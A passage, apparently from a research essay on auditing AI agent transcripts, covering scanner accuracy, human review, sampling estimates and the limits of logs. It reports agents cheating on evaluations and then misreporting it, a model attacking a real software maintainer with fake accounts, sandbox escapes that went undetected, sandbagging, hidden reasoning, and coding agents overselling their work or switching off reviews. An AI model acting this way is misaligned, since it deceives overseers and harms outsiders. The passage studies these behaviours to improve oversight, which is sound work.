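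*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), which identified the 14 kinds of failure in multi-agent systems, reports a kappa of 0.88 between human annotators. That is very high for such long and messy material, but the annotators reached it after several rounds of comparing labels, discussing differences and revising the definitions. Two people who had not worked out a shared reading this way would probably agree less, even with the same rubric.

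The same study tested OpenAI's o1 as an annotator. The model matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which works out to about 74% here. Chance agreement is high because most transcripts don't contain most kinds of failure, so an annotator can be right very often by answering "no".

Kappa can also be calculated for two human comparisons from earlier sections, and for GPT-5's check of the airline tasks.

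| Who labelled | What they labelled | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues' annotators, after revising the definitions together | Failures in multi-agent transcripts | – | 0.88 |
| o1 and Cemri and colleagues' annotators | Failures in multi-agent transcripts | 94% | 0.77 |
| Kirgis and colleagues and the Amazon team | Faulty airline tasks | 82% | 0.64 |
| Two annotators in *Catching One in Five* | Defects in coffee orders | 90% | 0.61 |
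| GPT-5 and Kirgis and colleagues | Faulty airline tasks | 72% | 0.44 |

On the airline tasks, the two human teams agreed with each other more than GPT-5 agreed with people. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5, which was given only one failed run per task. o1 agreed with trained annotators more than either of the less closely coordinated human pairs agreed with each other, so the table doesn't show that people are better readers in general. How carefully the labels are defined seems to matter at least as much as who applies them.

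High agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels are right, because annotators who train together can learn the same mistake, just as similar models can. A low kappa may simply reflect oversights. Most of the disagreements over the coffee orders arose because one annotator overlooked a defect, and the pair could settle those by looking again. But annotators might never settle a disagreement about whether an agent intended to cheat.

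Human investigators also have interests. METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions with METR, and could remove non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions and says that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to those conclusions. Its openness about these pressures is reassuring, but readers can't measure their effect any more easily than METR can measure Sol's bias.

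### When one example carries too much weight

A person who finds something extraordinary in a transcript naturally wants to tell people about it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warn against relying too much on such anecdotes. They compare research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend) with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers depended too heavily on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing, and that some AI research does the same.

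Washoe, a chimpanzee, reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Admirers thought she had invented a phrase, but she might simply have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace and colleagues later analysed more than 19,000 sign combinations from another chimpanzee, Nim. They also studied film of Nim's lessons and found that his teachers' signs had prompted much of his signing. Counting and close observation both helped to correct the original impression.

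Transcripts carry a similar risk, because an agent writes in fluent first-person prose and a few lines can suggest a whole personality. In the Hugging Face logs, one agent refused to take part in activity it recognised as malicious. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Someone who read only one of these transcripts could have reached very different conclusions about the agents' ethics depending on which one it was, whereas the counts show that refusal was the exception.

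METR's own language is open to this criticism in places, such as when it describes agents as showing "altruism" because they risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The behaviour is well documented, but the explanation is less certain. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated requests on the message board much like instructions. Testing this would mean running the same model under different conditions, for instance with messages that came from people or made no requests. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind most of the attack.

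Summerfield and colleagues' warning has a reasonable limit. One verified example proves that an agent *can* do something, and for a severe failure that may be all an evaluator needs, but it can't show how often the agent does it or why. Using models to read the logs doesn't remove this problem. Analysis agents selected many of METR's anecdotes, and in some cases the investigators couldn't read enough of the transcript to verify what had happened. Any bias in Sol's selection would therefore have shaped which examples people remember.

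### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A person's lapse of attention usually affects one transcript, and another reader has a good chance of catching it. A model that takes "approval from the board" at face value may do the same wherever a similar phrase appears. Kohli's figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose every reader misjudges 20% of difficult passages. If two readers' errors were unrelated, both would misjudge 4% of them. With a correlation of *φ*, the share rises to

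0.2² + *φ* × 0.2 × 0.8

Two models with a *φ* of 0.39 would both be wrong about 10% of the time, so the second model would miss half of the first one's errors. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a *φ* of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 and a shared error rate of 5% to 7%. Two people would therefore catch more of each other's mistakes than two models would, if the people and models were equally accurate. However, the human estimate comes from labels drawn at random from a large pool, and two colleagues who wrote a rubric together would probably make more similar errors.

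An evaluator who discovers that a scanner repeats an error can change the prompt and run it again on every transcript, and METR got somewhat better results by adjusting its prompts. Errors are harder to correct afterwards when people's standards shift as they read, as in criteria drift. A constant error also does little harm when comparing agents, because a scanner that is equally lenient towards all of them should leave their order roughly the same. However, Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the leniency often won't be equal, because a judge tends to be more lenient towards models that resemble it.

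Human errors can be systematic too. If one person reads all the transcripts, that person's blind spots recur throughout, just as a model's do. This is a danger in small teams like the one behind the Hugging Face investigation, whose three members worked together and relied on the same analysis.

Some errors affect people and models alike because the evidence is incomplete. Greenblatt says the investigators' understanding of what the agents were trying to do changed greatly on the last visit, when the investigators received the much larger set of transcripts. They had been missing parts of the story that they now consider essential. Reading the first 285 transcripts more carefully might have raised suspicions, but it couldn't have revealed what was in the other thousand.

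## What no reader can find in a log

The Hugging Face investigators could fill one gap by asking OpenAI for more transcripts. Other gaps remain however many transcripts a reader has, because the evidence never entered the log or because two quite different explanations would produce the same log. Even a perfect reader would need evidence from outside the log to fill these gaps.

### Gaps in the record

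Reasoning is often the largest missing piece. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, explains that the company's API never returns a model's raw chain of thought. Developers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. By default, recent Claude models return an empty reasoning field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which developers can send back but not read. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI also exposes only summaries, and that Google's API returns only a cryptographic signature. An evaluator who logs Claude Opus 5.5 on its default settings would see commands but no reasoning, even if the model had reasoned at length.

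A summary helps, but its reader depends on another model's judgement of what was important. The rest of the record matters too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites Algaba and colleagues, who used reasoning to predict whether answers were correct. How much summaries and full reasoning helped these predictions depended heavily on whether the reader could also see the prompt.

UK AISI has tested a scanner that was given only a model's actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest simulated sandbox (a restricted environment) without raising an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them overall. The scanner still caught nearly all the escapes that needed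 the most complicated steps. These figures don't show how many of the missed escapes could have been detected from the model's reasoning.

Tool output can be missing as well. If a scaffold shortens a long output before the agent sees it, the log still accurately records what the agent knew, but if the logging software shortens it afterwards, the agent may have read text that the reader can't see. In the calendar run, a log that kept only the first few lines of the version history might omit the change called "fix leap-year count", and the agent would seem to have guessed which change to copy.

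A log can also contain a false statement about the environment. According to the prompt in Anthropic's own incidents, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. A reader who believed the prompt would mistake an attack on a real company for an exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the company's first review missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

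Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that this search flagged. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Such a search can detect internet access only if it left a trace in the transcript.

Network records don't have this weakness, because the evaluator's own equipment logs each connection whatever the agent writes. They exposed UK AISI's own incident. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation. The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, dates the start of the agents' activity against real people and organisations to 25 July. UK AISI found 19 instances of this activity in 122 attempts at two challenges. The agents'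 attempts against real targets failed, and UK AISI knows of no real harm.

Network records can show that an agent contacted an outside machine, but they rarely show why, so someone still has to read the transcripts. Evaluators should store both where agents can't reach them, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack altered some transcripts.

### Reasoning that omits the cause

Even complete reasoning may not mention what caused an action. Researchers often test this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model reliably switches to C, the hint caused the switch, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a switch made without mentioning the hint as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the written reasoning. A reader with only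 the second transcript would see a plausible argument for C.

According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A reader who saw it discuss harmful hints might wrongly conclude that it generally reported what influenced it. Helpful hints, which include leaked answers, matter more to an evaluator looking for cheating.

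Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, and a kind of test for each:

| What may be wrong | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model settled on an answer, then wrote a justification | Add a cue that changes the answer | The reasoning doesn't mention the cue |
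| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Change or remove parts of the reasoning | Performance doesn't fall as the text would lead one to expect |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the reasoning but keep its meaning | Performance drops |

All of these tests involve running the model again, so closer reading can't replace them.

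*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found cases where reasoning was uninformative even though the model needed it to reach the answer, although its examples include a small model, Qwen3-8B. Newer models also have less need to write out their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models that UK AISI tested was about six minutes.

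A model's reasoning is still worth reading. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, which predates GPT-6 Astra, found that monitors did better when they could see the reasoning, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. But reasoning that mentions no problem is not evidence that nothing was wrong.

### What cheating models wrote and admitted

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, shows how common such silence is in agent logs. Five models attempted capture-the-flag tasks that each had a defined scope and rules. UK AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the scope to reach the goal by a shortcut.

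An LLM scanner read the reasoning and actions in every run and labelled both whole runs and individual actions. The researchers revised it several times to reduce false alarms. They also ran it on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. They treat its counts as lower bounds.

All five models tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs.

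The models often cheated without any sign of it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides at each step how much to write. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some, but in 40% of its cheating cases the reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action. UK AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it didn't have full access to their reasoning. In other cases, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

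When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Often they described the action and said it was allowed. UK AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

The scanner found GPT-5.6 Sol's silent cases because it had access to the actions, and a search of the reasoning alone would have missed them. The true share of silent cases may be higher than 40%, since a scanner is most likely to miss cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention and that looks harmless in the commands.

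In the most extreme case, UK AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. An alert like this doesn't depend on how the model describes its plan. The transcript would include what the code did on the outside machine only if the results came back to the model.

### Testing an explanation by changing one thing

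Transcripts can also contain a clear explanation that is wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. It called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. A reader could reasonably conclude that the model had made an honest mistake.

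Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). In long runs, the scaffold replaces the earlier history with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers added to the summary evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation. They then resumed the run in a simulation and separately asked the model about the situation.

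After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

An honest mistake about the maintainer therefore doesn't seem to explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in motivated reasoning, because all the clearly invalid arguments they identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Claude. A person who uses AI coding tools might well have the same file.

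These reruns are limited because they took place in a simulation and the evidence about what Mythos 5 believed comes from its own statements. It may have "believed" one thing when questioned and another while working. Even so, the original transcript could never have shown that the attack would continue after the excuse was gone. Looking for explicit reasoning about harm would not have helped much either, because only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any, depending on the model.

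### Failing on purpose

Suppose the agent in the calendar example knows the leap-year rule but submits a fix that makes every fourth year a leap year. The fix fails a hidden test on the year 1900, which wasn't a leap year, and the agent scores 0. An agent that had forgotten the exception for century years could have typed the same commands and submitted the same file.

A model's reasoning sometimes reveals that it intends to sandbag, as when o3 planned to answer test questions wrongly. METR's scanners depended on the reasoning more for detecting sandbagging than for detecting reward hacking. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* notes that Li and Siegel had mixed results when they looked for sandbagging by reading the reasoning. If a model can solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning, it may not need to write down a plan to fail an easy one deliberately.

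Repeated failures are more informative than a single one. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an agent is sandbagging on a task, and assumes a sandbagger would always fail. If an honest agent fails each attempt with probability *q*, then *k* failures in a row multiply the odds of sandbagging by (1 ÷ *q*)ᵏ.

| Failures in a row | Chance of sandbagging if an honest agent fails 30% of the time | Chance if an honest agent fails 70% of the time |
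|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 29% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 99% | 3% |

The answer depends heavily on *q*, which the transcripts of the failures don't contain. Evaluators have to estimate it from the agent's results on similar tasks, or from the results of similarly strong models on the same task. They also have to rule out a broken task, which would make honest agents fail every time too. A broken task is much less likely if comparable models pass.

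A competent sandbagger could defeat these comparisons by imitating a weaker model, passing the easy tasks and failing the hard ones. Evaluators might still expose it by changing the test conditions. For example, o3 expected a penalty for doing too well, so they could remove the penalty from the instructions and repeat the questions several times. A clear rise in the score would be strong evidence of sandbagging, while an unchanged score would be weaker evidence of honesty, because the model might have another reason to underperform.

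### Good behaviour under suspicion

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Considering this possibility doesn't mean the model believed it, and the model might have behaved just as well without the suspicion. But when a transcript shows it following the rules, a reader can't tell whether it usually does so or did so because someone might be checking.

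Excluding the runs in which the model wrote that it suspected a test wouldn't solve this. Out of 1,000 runs, about 40 would remain, and they might be unusual in other ways, such as having simpler tasks. A model can also suspect a test without writing that it does.

A model may attack targets it thinks are simulated when it otherwise wouldn't, and it may hold back when it thinks its alignment is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both effects in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. However, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often.

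The researchers therefore can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously when a model's output describes its surroundings as simulated, and Mythos 5 produced a similar description while attacking a real person.

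Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did in an audit discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, these readings connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

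A rerun can estimate both. In one test environment designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it covers only one environment. The 34% may also understate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat in real use, because the model could have suspected a test even without the added line.

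## Dividing the work between people and models

Evaluators can use reruns and network records to answer questions that they can't answer by reading logs. For information that is in the logs, they can run scanners over the whole collection and have people read the transcripts where human reading is most useful. The choice of transcripts depends on what the evaluators want to know.

### Choosing by aim

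Dubois and colleagues distinguish scanning for flags, where each flag leads to an action such as closing a loophole, from scanning for research, where the results support a general claim. Searching for any instance of a serious act, such as an attack on a real company, requires high recall because a single miss can defeat the purpose. A researcher estimating how often agents cheat can miss many cases, provided they know roughly how many they missed.

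Lowering a scanner's threshold to catch more cases may be worth the extra reading when the goal is to find an attack, but it would make little sense as a way to improve an estimate. The scanner in the running example catches 87 of 100 true cases among 10,000 transcripts and raises 582 flags. Suppose a lower threshold would raise its recall to 98% and its false positive rate from 5% to 20% (these two figures are invented). It would then raise 2,078 flags. At 40 minutes each, the extra 1,496 flags would take about 1,000 hours to read and would yield 11 more cases, or roughly 90 hours per case.

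| Aim | What the evaluator needs most | What people should read |
|---|---|---|
| Find any instance of a grave act | High recall | Every flag, at a low threshold and from more than one scanner |
| Estimate a rate | Known error rates | Random samples of both flagged and unflagged transcripts |
| Repair a benchmark | A few confirmed examples of each fault | Flags from as many different tasks as possible |
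| Compare two agents | Error rates measured separately for each agent | Random samples from both agents' runs |

### One procedure on 10,000 transcripts

An evaluator who wants to both find cases and estimate a rate could work as follows. The hours are based on the assumption that a person needs 40 minutes per transcript.

1. Read 50 transcripts that look odd from the outside, such as very short passes, and take notes (33 hours).
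2. Write the rubric from those notes and test it on other labelled transcripts.
3. Scan all 10,000 transcripts, which produces 582 flags.
4. Read all 582 flagged transcripts, confirming 87 and rejecting 495 (388 hours).
5. Read 300 transcripts picked at random from the 9,418 that the scanner did not flag (200 hours).

The reading takes about 620 hours, not counting the labels for step 2, compared with almost 6,700 hours for the whole collection. If the scanner cites message numbers and a reader can settle a flag in ten minutes, step 4 drops to 97 hours. Step 5 would still take as long, because an unflagged transcript has no citation to check.

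The estimate adds the two groups, which statisticians call strata:

total cases ≈ confirmed flags + (cases in the sample ÷ sample size) × unflagged transcripts

If the 300 unflagged transcripts contain no cases, the best estimate is 87. But by the rule of three, up to about 1% of the 9,418 unflagged transcripts, or 94, could still be cases, so the total lies roughly between 87 and 181. Unlike the corrections for a scanner's raw count, this calculation doesn't use error rates measured elsewhere, but it does assume the readers are accurate.

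The range is wide because the sample has only 300 transcripts. In the example, the scanner missed 13 cases, and a random sample of 300 would include none of them about two times in three. If the sample contains none, the evaluator can conclude only that the scanner's recall is at least 48% (87 ÷ 181). Pooling all 882 labelled transcripts and computing recall in the usual way would then give 100%, which badly overstates the scanner's recall because the scanner had flagged every case in the pool.

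More reading narrows the range, as long as the sample stays empty:

| Unflagged transcripts read | Hours | Most cases that could remain | Range for the total | Chance of an empty sample if 13 remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 94 | 87–181 | 66% |
| 600 | 400 | 47 | 87–134 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 667 | 28 | 87–115 | 23% |
| 2,000 | 1,333 | 14 | 87–101 | 4% |

The result in the last row would be rare. Someone who read 2,000 unflagged transcripts would typically find about three of the 13 missed cases. The estimate would then be 87 + (3 ÷ 2,000) × 9,418, or about 101, very close to the true total of 100. The upper limit on the rate, given three cases in a sample of *n*, is about 7.75 ÷ *n*, so the total would lie between 90 and roughly 124.

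Without the scanner, if people had read 882 transcripts at random from the whole collection, the same number as in steps 4 and 5, they would have found about nine cases and estimated the total at between roughly 53 and 178. The upper limit is almost the same as with the scanner, because in the combined procedure it depends entirely on the 300 unflagged transcripts. The scanner's main advantage is that people end up with 87 actual cases to investigate instead of about nine.

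The same is true of targeted reading of the unflagged transcripts. Suppose a second scanner flags another 200 of them and people confirm eight cases, bringing the total to 95. Those eight matter a lot if each case is an attack. But 9,218 transcripts remain unflagged, and even if a random sample of 300 contains no cases, there could be up to 92 more. The range becomes 95 to 187, and the evaluator is no more certain how many cases are left.

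### Labels that the scanner hasn't influenced

Both the estimate and any measurement of the scanner depend on human labels, so people should assign them without knowing what the scanner decided. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled excerpts from community conversations by theme, some with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 and some without. People who saw suggestions adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed. When the researchers scored the models against those labels, the models' measured performance rose significantly.

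The suggestions didn't save time. On the main set of conversations, people took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although the slower groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. People would probably defer less when checking whether an agent edited a test file, because that takes less interpretation than identifying themes in a conversation. Judging whether an agent meant to cheat seems more like identifying themes.

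In the combined procedure, an evaluator could shuffle the 582 flagged transcripts together with the 300 unflagged ones and hide which were flagged. This should also weaken the low-prevalence effect, because about 10% of the mixed pile would be cases. But hiding the flags also hides the citations, so every transcript takes the full 40 minutes. To save time, the evaluator could instead read most of the flagged transcripts with citations and a random portion of them blind, then check whether the two sets of labels differ.

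Evaluators should also test a rubric on different transcripts from the ones they used to write it. If the collection has ten runs of each task, they should hold out whole tasks, because a rubric that describes how an agent cheated in one run will probably match the same trick in the other nine. Nobody has a good rule for how large the held-out set should be, and Dubois and colleagues list this among the open questions.

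After any change to the scanner's model or prompt, an evaluator can retest it on stored human labels, as CAISI does, paying only for the model calls. But those labels are biased toward cases that the old scanner flagged. In the running example, they can be used to check whether a new scanner catches the 87 cases the old one flagged, but they include almost none of the 13 it missed. Someone still has to read anything that the new scanner flags and the old one didn't.

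Evaluators need new labels for a new agent because it may cheat in ways that no earlier agent did, and because the scanner's error rates can change even if the behaviour doesn't, as Fiedler's two biology models showed. Evaluators without labels of their own can start with METR's public *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), but its transcripts all come from models that were available by October 2025, so a scanner's good results on them are only weak evidence of how well it will work on an agent released a year later.

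### When people defer to the flag

Combining people and models also creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the research on this bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook something the system didn't flag. False alarms can have the opposite effect and lead people to ignore the system altogether. That may be the larger danger when six flags in seven are wrong, as in the running example. Something similar happened when peralice mistook true flags for grader bugs.

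The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while annotating. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. Rejecting a model's flag in a log can also take extra work, because the reviewer may need to read the surrounding transcript, whereas confirming the flag can take one glance at the cited message.

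McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied a team of this kind in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that the bugs' locations were known. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer.

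Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. CriticGPT is long out of date, but the pattern is relevant to reading flags. People who start from a model's output mostly filter it, so reading the 582 flags removes false alarms but finds few of the problems the model missed. The random sample of unflagged transcripts therefore has to be a separate step.

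In a controlled study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and a Google DeepMind model check 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers for factual accuracy. The model was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people were more accurate than the model (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the human ratings for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

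The researchers then gave people different parts of the model's work on the difficult sentences:

| What people saw | When the model's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct (no significant change) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | Significantly worse than with no assistance |

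Showing raters the model's verdict and reasoning helped them most when the model was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence helped without this harm and raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, though some of that gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, when the raters had more experience, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the verdict with everything else made them less accurate overall. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on the model.

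The natural equivalent for log reading is to show people the messages that a scanner cites but hide its verdict until they have recorded their own. *Trusting the Tool* reports that making people decide before they see the advice reduces over-reliance. Dividing transcripts by the scanner's confidence is harder to copy. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by running their model 50 times per sentence and counting how often it gave the same verdict, which would be expensive for a long transcript. Sending only uncertain cases to people would also have missed the clock trick, which METR's scanner scored 0.

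Summaries of agent transcripts can cause a similar problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Each person judged four answers with the ordinary step-by-step record and four with a guided version, which listed the task's requirements, marked whether each was met, and linked each one to the relevant steps. Half of the answers were wrong.

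People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the guided version, compared with 271 with the other. But the published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, and their confidence in those mistakes was higher with the guided one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The marks on the display may have been partly to blame, because they repeated the agent's claims. If the agent's claim to have met a requirement was wrong, the display still showed a green tick. In an earlier round of the research, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in the same way in the Hugging Face investigation.

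Twelve people are too few for precise figures, and checking one cited message is easier than judging a whole answer. These checks took about four minutes each, and at that speed one person could get through all 582 flags in 39 hours. The result is still a reason to doubt a count of "confirmed" cases produced that quickly.

### The 2% figure for coding agents

Zhang's August 2026 study for Transluce combined the methods, though some uncertainty remains in the result. The researchers read coding sessions and chose two behaviours to measure. "Overselling" means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the agent's work without permission, for example by switching off a required review, merging the code and switching the review back on.

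Claude Fable drafted a rubric for each behaviour from a short description and a set of annotated transcripts, and people rewrote it where necessary. They ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases flagged as severe, and compared the results with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts. After several revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the strongest case that the behaviour was absent for each severe flag, then decided whether to overturn the flag. People reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again. Claude Opus 5 did the final judging.

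| Sessions | Behaviour | All cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public dataset | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce's own | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The rates of about 2% apply only to SWE-chat. Across all the sessions in the study, the severe rate for each behaviour was closer to 1%. The large gap between the two collections is a reason not to apply either figure to coding agents in general. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half, perhaps because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules that an agent could break and most other users had fewer checks to evade. Without those 41 cases, SWE-chat's severe evasion rate would fall to about 1.1%.

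The line between severe and milder cases matters even more. Only about one in 19 cases of overselling counted as severe, so a slightly looser definition could have multiplied the rate of severe cases. Zhang counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone was enough to prove it, and couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered without the full code. Some users also seemed content to let the agent skip the usual process, so it's debatable whether those cases were evasion.

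The severe flags are probably mostly right because the checking concentrated on false alarms, but Zhang gives no figure for precision or recall. At the final SWE-chat rates, 100 random sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each behaviour, too few to measure either. GPT-5.6 Sol was a sensible choice of reviewer because it came from a different developer than the judge and nearly all the SWE-chat agents, which were Claude models. It reviewed only severe flags, though, so it could remove false alarms but not find missed cases.

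The judge probably misses some cases. Zhang found that omissions, such as calling work ready to merge without having started the required review, are harder to detect than active misconduct, because the judge has to check the whole transcript for something that isn't there. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would put an upper limit on how many cases the judge missed. SWE-chat had about 95 severe evasion flags in 4,990 sessions. If all of them were right and 300 random unflagged sessions contained no cases, there could still be up to 49 more, and the true rate would be between 1.9% and 2.9%.
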